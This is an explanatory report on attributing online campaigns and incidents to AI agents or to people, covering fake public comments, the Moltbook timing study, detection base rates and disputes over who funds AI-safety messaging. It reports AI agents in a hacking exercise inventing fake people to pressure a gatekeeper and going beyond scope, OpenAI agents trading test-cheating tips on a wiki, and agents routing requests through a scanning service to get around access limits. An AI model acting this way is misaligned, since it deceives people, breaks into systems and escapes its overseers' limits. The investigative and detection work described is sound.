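It is less clear whether to call the deception unprompted. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some prompts contained mistakes that led agents to believe they could solve the exercise only by going beyond its intended scope. But some agents with correct instructions also went beyond that scope.

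Researchers interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about what to emphasise. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Mitchell's point explains the hacking better than the invention of fake people. Being asked to hack in a training exercise would not excuse a human penetration tester who invented colleagues to pressure a stranger.

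The case can't be used to estimate how often unauthorised actions occur in ordinary use. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and most came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI also could not tell when the agent interpreted its surroundings as real and when as part of the test. Transcripts can show what people asked for, but not always how a model interpreted its situation.

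### How outsiders link agents to a developer

In the MJ Rathbun case, everyone knew which agent had acted but not what its operator had told it. In September 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, instead had records of thousands of web requests and had to work out whose agents had sent them. Those agents were collecting data and sometimes trying to break into websites, not persuade anyone, but investigators could use the same reasoning on an influence campaign.

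Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents had made more than 15,000 edits in about two months to DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, where they exchanged tips on cheating in tests. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but this was weak evidence by itself because anybody could choose such a name. The activity's abrupt stop after visitors connected to OpenAI had looked at the site was stronger evidence. According to TechSpot, the researchers' evidence also included traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud and requests from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

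Once OpenAI had confirmed one swarm, investigators could compare other activity with it. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had been sending requests through this service to get around limits on their internet access. Thousands of these requests had a small program packed into the web address. Such requests became common in mid-April, targeted many of the same sources as the wiki swarm, and collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity.

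Cable and colleagues were more confident in some of their findings than in others. A week later, they published more cases in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), again separating the stronger links from the weaker ones.

| Activity | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to hack Data USA and an Australian health institute, May and June 2026 | Targets, tactics and timing in common with the wiki swarm | Directly linked to the swarm that OpenAI confirmed |
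| Attempt to hack a University of New Mexico library, May 2026 | Similar methods on the same scanning service | Agents, but no direct link to that swarm |
| Attempt to hack Library and Archives Canada, May and June 2026 | Similar tactics in a similar period | Not confidently attributed to OpenAI |
| Bursts of simpler data requests, November 2025 | Some of the same sources | Less confidence that the same agents were involved |

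The researchers could sometimes infer an agent's task without seeing its prompt. In June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, and over 10,000 of these carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all the tagged requests were for combinations of year, state and measure that matched one question about school counsellors and racial bullying in four southern states, from a public test of web research. The agents had evidently been trying to answer that question, and one had tried a basic hacking technique while doing so.

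An agent gathering material on an AI researcher might leave a similar trail of searches about her, but it might need only a few dozen requests, spread over sites that don't publish their visitor records. The wiki agents also often reused phrases and gave themselves odd names. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had his own AI agent search for these, and a volunteer group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). An operator who knew this could tell agents to vary their names and wording.

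OpenAI had built these agents' models and was also running the agents, so a link to OpenAI identified the operator. In most campaigns, a link to the model's developer would not identify the operator. If a lobbying firm's agent used an OpenAI model, the same kind of evidence might lead only to OpenAI and not to the firm.

Knowing who operated an agent may not settle what it did, either. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got around repeated blocks to reach non-public files on a Medicare statistics site. But Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the site's archived code had directed visitors to a page that required no login. Neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's logs. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government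 websites without authorization* that OpenAI apologised a few days later for its agents' unauthorised access to Australian government sites. The apology makes OpenAI's responsibility clear, but outsiders would still need the logs to check how the agent got in.

### People who pose as agents

Investigators can also mistake a person for an AI. Moltbook, a discussion site supposedly only for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and within days its agents appeared to be founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. Security researchers then found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that people could post directly as any agent.

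Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to separate agents working alone from those that people were steering. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, while a person may tell an agent to post at any moment. Li measured the irregularity of each account's posts with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

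An account with gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1 and 3.9 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.04. If the gaps are 0.5, 1, 12, 0.5 and 6 hours, the average is still four hours but the CoV is above 1. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. None of the six viral stories that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

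The method can mistake autonomous activity for human direction, and vice versa. An agent that reacts to events will post irregularly even without human intervention, and an operator can write "attack this researcher" in the instruction file and leave the agent to post on a regular schedule. Li also looked for signs of human influence in the content, such as promotional language, and found no significant association between these signs and the timing. Li interprets this as two separate kinds of influence, but it might also mean that one of the measures doesn't work well.

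Li's best check used an unplanned outage. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, much more than their usual share. This suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, though not that the owners wrote the posts.

Shambaugh cited this research as evidence for his 5% explanation, describing it as an estimate that 54% of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots". But Li's figure is a share of accounts, not activity, and it includes agents that wrote their own posts after a person prompted them. Shambaugh said he wasn't sure which of these the figure meant.

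People on both sides of AI policy could gain by falsely claiming that an AI agent acted on its own. Someone who wanted to prove that AI is dangerous could attack a regulator while posing as a rogue agent. A contractor for an AI company could order a smear and later claim that an agent had misunderstood its instructions. The claim that an AI acted on its own therefore needs the same evidence as any other accusation, preferably logs that someone other than the operator can confirm.

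### People who campaign for a model

Investigators could also mistake a campaign by a model's supporters for one run by the model itself. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after many users protested. Users protested again when OpenAI withdrew the model in February 2026. Some had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and they said so openly.

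Suppose that such users ask their favourite model to draft letters to a researcher who has called for its withdrawal. The researcher receives hundreds of machine-written messages with similar phrasing, all arguing that the model should stay available. Like the small-business owners' emails to the senator, the letters express the views of real people. This is therefore neither an influence operation nor an AI system acting alone, even though the letters look like the work of a system trying to prevent its own withdrawal.

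A model could still contribute to such a campaign by encouraging its users' attachment or suggesting that they protest. Investigators could tell from the chat logs who raised the idea first. If the model raised it with many users who had not mentioned its withdrawal, that would be a serious finding. If it only agreed with users who were already upset, the more likely explanation would be that chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear.

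### Has an AI system campaigned against oversight by itself?

No public evidence establishes that an AI system has campaigned against AI oversight on its own initiative. MJ Rathbun is the closest case in subject matter, because it attacked someone for enforcing a rule about AI agents, but its operator may have ordered the attack and at least supervised it badly. The AISI agent is the best-documented case of unprompted deception against a gatekeeper, but it was trying to finish a hacking exercise. Most of the manifestos against humanity on Moltbook came from accounts that people seem to have been steering.

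Agents have also started to lobby officials for their users. In November 2026 Meta locked the Facebook pages of Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, after he handed them over to an AI agent he calls Baby Mia. Koebler (2026) reports in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* that the agent contacted Senator Tim Scott's office, complained to two federal regulators, emailed journalists and faxed the White House. Thomas says he let it handle everything, including a lawsuit against Meta, which made the agent. Scott's office listed "Baby Mia" as an AI assistant to keep informed about the case.

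The agent acted openly and was pursuing its user's complaint. If Thomas's account is right, though, an agent can choose which officials to approach and keep pressing them without detailed orders. The same behaviour would be much harder to recognise if the agent were serving a hidden client or pursuing an aim that nobody had given it.

The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because nobody seems to be looking systematically. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking online if anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents, and he linked to Shambaugh's case. Matias (2026) expects both accidental and directed harassment to become more common. The companies that test unreleased models would hold the best evidence, and they don't always volunteer it. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki swarm for weeks before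 the public did, and Nolan reports that no American law required the company to disclose it.

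## How can regulators and legislators check who is writing to them?

Senator Scott's office knew that Baby Mia was an AI assistant and knew whose complaint it was pursuing. But an official who receives thousands of emails about a proposed rule usually has only each sender's name and message. Staff can contact some of the senders and ask whether they wrote the emails. This is cheap and needs no special software, but staff learn little if few people reply. How much a fake name matters depends on what the official hopes to learn from the emails.

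### What a comment counts for

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it publishes the text and invites anyone to comment in writing. The comments go into a public file called a docket. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency generally has to consider every relevant comment and justify its final decision with reasons and evidence. Because the agency doesn't count comments as votes, one engineer who explains why a proposed test of AI models wouldn't work may achieve more than ten thousand people who only say they oppose it.

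An agency would be unwise to ignore a good argument because it came under a false name. False factual claims do more damage, because the agency may base a rule on something that never happened. For example, a comment might describe how an AI system harmed a nurse's patients when neither the nurse nor the patients exist.

Legislators may consider how many letters they receive on an issue. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who study politics at Cornell University, explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that writing a letter takes effort, so politicians have long treated a large number of letters as a sign that voters care. A letter from an invented constituent therefore misleads a legislator about how many voters care, even if its argument is sound.

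An article from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that federal agencies should take mass expressions of public opinion more seriously. An agency that followed this advice would have more reason to check that its commenters are real people.

### Fake comments and letters, 2017 to 2020

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021). Broadband for America, an industry group that wanted the repeal, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fakes, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 50 cents each. Another 7.7 million came from a 19-year-old college student who opposed the repeal, according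 to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

The fakes were recognisable from their text, and at least ten comments were submitted under the name "Elvis Presley". Kreps and Kriner report that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. Other comments came from templates with interchangeable phrases. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes one such sentence, which had eight parts with three options for each. That gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions, but software can easily recognise them as the same sentence.

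Matching texts couldn't show who had paid for them. The Attorney General's investigation traced the industry's fakes to lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketing campaigns. It found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, although they had ignored warning signs, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. In 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for the repeal, three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

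In October 2019 Weiss tested whether a federal website would detect machine-written comments that didn't repeat one another. He trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 real comments about state plans to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The model generated 179,034 comments about a similar plan in Idaho. Weiss read about 2,000 of them, threw out half, and used a program to submit the remaining 1,001 to Medicaid.gov over four days. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the site received.

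After 897 comments, the site stopped accepting connections from Weiss's internet address. His program switched to addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt, which worked without further trouble. Weiss asked 108 online workers, who had passed a test on easier examples, to tell his comments from the others. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. He had added a short tag to each fake so officials could identify it, and he withdrew them all after the comment period.

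Weiss had removed the worst comments by hand, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-2 wrote unaided. Even so, one comment he kept described a daughter who was "laid off from her job one week after her termination". The online workers also saw only the text, while an official with the server's records could have noticed that nearly 900 comments about Idaho came from one address in Massachusetts.

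In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether state legislators would reply to machine-written letters as often as to human-written ones. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and GPT-3 generated more letters from these examples. The researchers then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators. Reply rates differed by only 2% overall, and there was almost no difference on gun control and health policy. Legislators replied somewhat less often to the machine-written letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, and slightly more often on education, though the education difference may have been chance.

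The small difference suggests that staff were not filtering out the machine-written letters, though a reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, since an office may answer all its mail politely. One letter that did arouse suspicion began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father". Kreps and Kriner expected such mistakes to become rarer as models improved. They advised staff to be wary of letters without details about the district, but an operator can now supply those easily. For example, the Chinese operators who posted about electricity bills had ChatGPT work from a regional newspaper.

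### Emails to California's air regulators

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with fewer than ten comments on most agenda items. The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but didn't say who had paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility.

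The agency's staff had noticed that several messages came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, and that one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that staff looked at language patterns and metadata, then asked 172 of the named senders whether they had sent a comment or let somebody send one for them. Five people replied. Two said yes and three said they knew nothing about it, Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* As the agency said, five answers were too few to draw a definitive conclusion.

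A coalition of local governments was less careful, telling California legislators that "many" of the people contacted had not known about the messages and that the consultant had used AI to generate all 20,000. Both claims appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public participation. But only three people had denied writing, and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company didn't use AI in this campaign. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of that. CiviClick's records could show whether it used AI. If Clevinger is right, the main question is whether people consented to the use of their names.

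The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules too, according to Klink, and a federal prosecutor had warned of a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

Regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received similar emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. A watchdog group obtained 85 of them, and at least ten of the named senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not agreed to the emails, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). The Sierra Club campaigns for stricter rules, but the denials came from the residents themselves. At least ten of the 85 emails, or about 12%, were therefore unauthorised. The true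 share could be much higher if the newspaper reached only some of the senders.

Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council, the business group behind the campaign, about $150,000 between April and June 2026. The council didn't explain what the money was for. The emails had already become public in March, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded them.

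Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline. The supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

None of these cases involved AI policy, so they can't show how many comments on AI rules are fake. Officials could still use the same checks on a docket about AI audits. They could avoid the South Coast agency's main difficulty by planning for people who don't reply.

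### What a sample of senders can show

The South Coast replies are consistent with almost any share of the comments being unauthorised. If the denials were accurate, at least 3 of the 172 comments (1.7%) were unauthorised. If all 167 people who didn't reply would also have denied writing, the figure would be 170 (98.8%). Three of the five replies were denials, but that 60% rate is not a reliable estimate for all the comments. Even if those five people were a random sample of the senders, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 95%.

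People who reply to the agency's message probably differ from those who don't. An invented person can't answer, while someone whose name was stolen may be angry and answer at once. A real supporter may mistake the message for spam. Some denials will be wrong, because a person can click "send" on a campaign's web page and forget about it.

Suppose that an agency receives 20,000 comments on a proposed rule about AI audits. Its staff choose 200 at random and contact the senders. Of these, 120 confirm that they wrote, 30 deny it and 50 don't reply. If n is the number of people contacted, r the number who reply and d the number who deny writing, then

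lowest possible share of fakes = d / n = 30/200 = 15%

highest possible share of fakes = (d + n − r) / n = (30 + 50)/200 = 40%

If these shares hold for the whole docket, it contains between 3,000 and 8,000 fake comments. The sample might also be unrepresentative by chance. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in the sample and n is the sample size. That is about 5 percentage points for the lower share and 7 for the higher one, so the full range is roughly 10% to 47%, or 2,000 to 9,400 fake comments.

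The agency can now either phone the people who didn't reply or contact another 200 senders. In this table, phoning produces 30 more answers, ten of them denials, and the second group of 200 responds exactly as the first did.

| Stage | Confirmed | Denied | Silent | Possible share of fakes in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 people | 120 | 30 | 50 | 15% to 40% |
| Same 200, after phone calls | 140 | 40 | 20 | 20% to 30% |
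| 400 people, without phone calls | 240 | 60 | 100 | 15% to 40% |

A larger sample reduces the margin of error but not the uncertainty about people who don't reply, so fifty phone calls are more useful here than 200 extra emails.

Even if 100 randomly chosen senders all confirm that they wrote their comments, as many as 3% of the comments could still plausibly be fake, which is 600 in a docket of 20,000. But a small sample is enough to rule out wholesale fraud. The state senator who received three hundred emails about the audit bill could have her staff phone 20 of the senders at random. If half the emails were fake, the chance that all 20 were genuine would be less than one in a million.

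If 2,000 emails came through one advocacy company, staff will learn more by sampling that batch separately than by sampling the whole docket, where genuine comments from elsewhere would dilute the fakes. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets residents search the South Coast comments for their own names. It can help victims come forward, but it can't replace a random sample for estimating what share of the comments is fake, because nobody knows how many people looked and found nothing wrong.

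### Sorting comments without identifying anyone

Officials can also sort the comments themselves or ask for more information before accepting them.

| Check | What it can establish | How an operator could evade it | Burden on real commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Which comments share a text | Reword every comment | None, if staff still record every signature |
| Grouping by argument | Which points need an answer | Invent many different arguments | Small, but staff may overlook an unusual point |
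| Contacting a random sample | How many named senders deny writing | Invent people and answer their email | A message to a few people |
| Confirming by emailed link | That somebody controls the address | Create thousands of mailboxes | An extra step, and a working email address |
| Checking identity documents | That a real person took part | Pay or persuade real people to take part | Loss of anonymity, and exclusion of people without documents |

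The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies use software to remove duplicate comments. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) also suggests that agencies encourage campaigns to submit one comment with many signatures, which would give staff less to read without treating form letters as fraud. The campaign group Free Press worried that an earlier draft might still portray genuine mass comments as a disruption. Removing duplicates would have exposed most of the fake comments from 2017 but none of Weiss's.

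Software can group reworded comments by meaning, as the best detector in the Telegram tests did with posts. Weiss's examples of his own comments fall into six main groups, including loss of insurance coverage, paperwork, cost and personal experience. An official could have answered the arguments in those groups without knowing that a program had submitted more than half the docket. A federal agency has to weigh reasons, so grouping makes it nearly pointless to send it the same argument a thousand times. Grouping helps a legislator much less, because she wants to know how many of her constituents hold each view. Both the agency and the legislator still need to check claims of personal experience if their decision depends on them.

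Grouping can still leave an agency with a lot of work if an operator uses a model to produce hundreds of different objections. The agency may have to consider each relevant one, so a campaign could delay a rule without persuading anyone. Real people can have the same effect. The California committee's analysis describes Objector, a British service that finds grounds for opposing a planning application and writes the letter. Its users may be real neighbours with real complaints, whom an identity check wouldn't screen out.

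### Identity checks, anonymity and access

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require commenters to identify themselves, though agencies may choose to ask for identifying information, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Anonymity may matter more than usual for AI rules. An employee of an AI company who knows that a safety test is inadequate might tell a regulator only if the comment can't be traced to her. Requiring every commenter to show a passport could keep the best-informed comment out of the docket while still letting in thousands from real people who were paid to offer support.

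Lighter checks exclude fewer people but stop fewer fakes. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. They are a weaker defence now than in 2019 because AI agents can interpret images and operate a browser. Experts quoted in Planning Magazine suggest asking for a ZIP code, or confirming commenters' identities and then letting them comment anonymously. Asking for a ZIP code might stop a crude program, but an operator with a marketing database already has people's addresses. Confirming identities would give better protection if commenters trust the agency to keep their names separate from their comments.

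Charging a fee for each submission would make it expensive to send fakes in bulk. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information charges €50 for an appeal, so 20,000 false appeals would cost €1 million. The same fee would keep many ordinary people from commenting on a rule, while a company could easily pay it for a few dozen employees.

*Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (TheStory.ie, 2026) reports that the Irish office stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026 because of long, inaccurate AI-written submissions. People must now use a web form or the post. Officials thought the form would make appeals shorter and easier to read, but one pointed out that anybody could paste AI text into it, and others worried about people who struggle with technology. The office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of a risk from automated appeals.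 The change addresses workload but does little to show who is writing.

California has tried to separate fake participation from honest use of AI. SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, says that an AI system is not a "person" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026) forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own letters if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation.

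The law's new ban applies only to fakes made with AI, so it might not cover the South Coast emails if Clevinger's account is correct, although other laws on fraud or impersonation might. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that large AI companies must provide in California. But according to the committee's analysis, those tools cover images, audio and video, so they probably won't help with an email.

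Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They asked how officials could decide that a comment came from an AI without questioning the person who sent it, and pointed out that people may speak at local meetings under an alias. They also feared that an agency might ignore a troublesome citizen by claiming she was an AI. The committee added the protection for people who use AI themselves, but the law still doesn't say what evidence an official needs before dismissing a comment.

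## When is the evidence strong enough to accuse someone in public?

A journalist or researcher who publishes a list of suspected fake accounts may wrongly brand many real people as impostors at once, whereas an official who wrongly dismisses an email ignores one person. The strength of a public accusation depends on how often the test makes mistakes and how common fake accounts are among those tested.

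### Why an accurate test can be wrong half the time

Suppose that 10,000 accounts are attacking the AI audit bill and 200 of them belong to a covert campaign, so the base rate is 2%. A test catches 90% of the campaign accounts, or 180. Its false positive rate is 2%, so it also flags 196 of the 9,800 innocent accounts. Only 180 of the 376 flagged accounts, about 48%, belong to the campaign.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The vertical bar means "given":

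P(campaign | flag) = P(flag | campaign) × P(campaign) / P(flag)

In this example, the share of flags that are right is 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.0376, or 48%, where 0.0376 is the share of all accounts that the test flags (376 out of 10,000). If the false positive rate were 0.1%, the test would flag only about ten innocent accounts, and 95% of its flags would be right.

The base rate matters as much as the test does:

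| Campaign accounts among the 10,000 | Correct flags at a 2% false positive rate | Correct flags at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 64% |
| 200 | 48% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 99.6% |

Investigators rarely know which row applies to their case. They may not know the false positive rate either, since detectors that do well on long articles can do badly on short posts.

A second kind of evidence helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose that 60% of the campaign accounts were created in the same two weeks, compared with 3% of innocent ones. Of the accounts that the test flagged, about 108 campaign accounts and six innocent ones were also created in those weeks. Accusing only these accounts raises the share of correct accusations from 48% to 95%, but the investigator catches 108 campaign accounts instead of 180.

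A second text detector may add nothing. Many innocent people get flagged because they used a chatbot, and another detector will flag them for the same reason. If, among the accounts the first detector flagged, the second flags 95% of the campaign accounts and 95% of the innocent ones, the share of correct accusations stays at 48%. Two detectors can make unrelated mistakes about who wrote a text, as Pangram's free model and Binoculars did on old web pages, and still both flag innocent people who used a chatbot. If a quarter of the innocent accounts had used one, even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 2,450 of them along with the 200 campaign accounts, so fewer than 8% of the accounts it flagged would belong to the campaign.

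It is easier to show that a network exists than to show that a particular account belongs to it. If there were no campaign, about six of the 10,000 accounts would fail both the original test and the creation-date check by chance. An investigator who finds 114 can be confident that a network exists without knowing the base rate, as long as the error rates are about right. But a published list of those 114 accounts would name about six innocent people.

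An investigator needs to be more certain when a mistake would do more harm. If wrongly naming a real person does 19 times as much harm as correctly naming a fake account does good, it is worth naming an account only when the probability that it is fake exceeds 19/20, or 95%. Describing the network without naming anyone would avoid most of that harm.

### "Not organic and local"

In May 2026 the US Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, said of the opposition to data centres, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money," NPR reported. Some foreign money or accounts could be involved even if nearly all the opposition was local. To show that the opposition wasn't organic, Burgum would need evidence that foreign activity explained a large part of it. But most Americans told pollsters that they opposed data centres in their communities. The Interior Department did not answer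 detailed questions about his claims, according to Reader Supported News' *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration*.

Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) lists several examples from industry groups, including a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which has 44,000 followers and repeatedly warns that data centres will harm the state. The owner's location in Bangladesh is good evidence of a misleading identity but not of Chinese involvement, and people also run fake local pages to earn advertising money. In another example, an account based in Africa repeated complaints, already reported by The New York Times, about a data centre in Georgia. The groups admitted to Axios that they couldn't say precisely how many of the posts came from China and its proxies.

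The financial evidence is no better. Fox News cites more than $13 million that environmental donors gave to three organisations, but says it is unclear whether any of the money was meant for opposing data centres. Raw Story's *'Gaslighting 101'* reports that another cited donation, $460,000 to a Utah political committee in 2022, went to an unsuccessful Senate campaign.

These claims had consequences anyway. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion about data centres, and House Republicans wrote to the White House and the FBI, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. The data-centre investor Kevin O'Leary linked two Utah organisations to China and named some of their current and former employees, but later said he had no evidence against the organisations. He said his staff had examined IP addresses, which can show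 roughly where somebody connected from but not who paid them. One of the organisations is a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. Gabi Finlayson, a partner there, told NPR that nobody paid it to make content, "let alone any foreign government".

Some real activity lay behind the suspicion. DiResta (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that X announced in late August 2026 that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Of these, 200, or about one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. A headline about 200,000 Chinese bots would be accurate, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a description of the data-centre debate.

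### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X saying that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

Sceptics offered two versions of the stunt theory. In one, the warning was publicity for Anthropic, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. In the other, a movement worried about AI arranged the warning to win regulation. Stauffer (2026) noted in the headline of *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the warning coincided with a push for new rules. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues for the second version more fully in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI catastrophe who belonged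 to an organised ideological group before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and who had that group's support in choosing when to issue the warning. But Goertzel also thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

The best evidence against the first version is financial. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Anthropic could have secretly compensated him for giving up the shares, but nobody has produced any sign that it did.

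*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said that the company has no plan yet. That would be a strange thing for a company to advertise, so it is some evidence against the idea that the statements were advertising. It doesn't count against Goertzel's version, because two sincere people with the same beliefs would say the same things whether or not friends had helped with the publicity.

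The post's huge audience doesn't show whether the post was sincere or staged. Obsolete argues that no astroturf campaign could get over 100 million views in a day, because if it could, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a fair point about fake accounts, but real people can spread a staged post, and professionals can also help launch a sincere one. In an interview that Gizmodo quotes, Coxon said the post's reach was "basically a question of timing", because AI systems had recently been escaping from their test environments.

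Even if Goertzel is right about the planning, he hasn't described an influence operation. Coxon posted under his own name about his own job. Whistleblowers often consult friends, lawyers and journalists before they speak, and belonging to a movement is different from concealing a sponsor. To call Coxon a plant, an accuser would need evidence that someone paid or instructed him, or that he lied about who he was.

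### Open funding and hidden funding

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the philanthropy Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. To show that this "propaganda money" had an effect, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, according to Fortune (2025). The two countries differ in many other ways, including what their media may publish, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one donor.

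AI safety groups spend money on persuasion and talk about it openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on the nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society.

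An organisation that tells a newspaper whom it pays isn't running a covert campaign, though someone may reasonably object that rich donors are distorting the debate. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going into both camps had polarised the field. The organisation can still be judged on whether viewers of each video could tell who had paid for it. Build American AI's influencers labelled their posts as advertisements without naming the advertiser, and a creator paid by a safety group who did the same would deserve the same criticism.

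Funding for journalists is a harder case. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* accuses donors of steering coverage through Tarbell, a programme that supports reporters who write about AI. It concedes that no public memo shows anyone giving those reporters orders, but argues that donors can steer coverage just by choosing which reporters to pay. Donors can influence which subjects get covered without telling reporters what to write, so readers should be able to find out about the grants. But that influence doesn't show that the stories are false or that the reporters deceived anyone.

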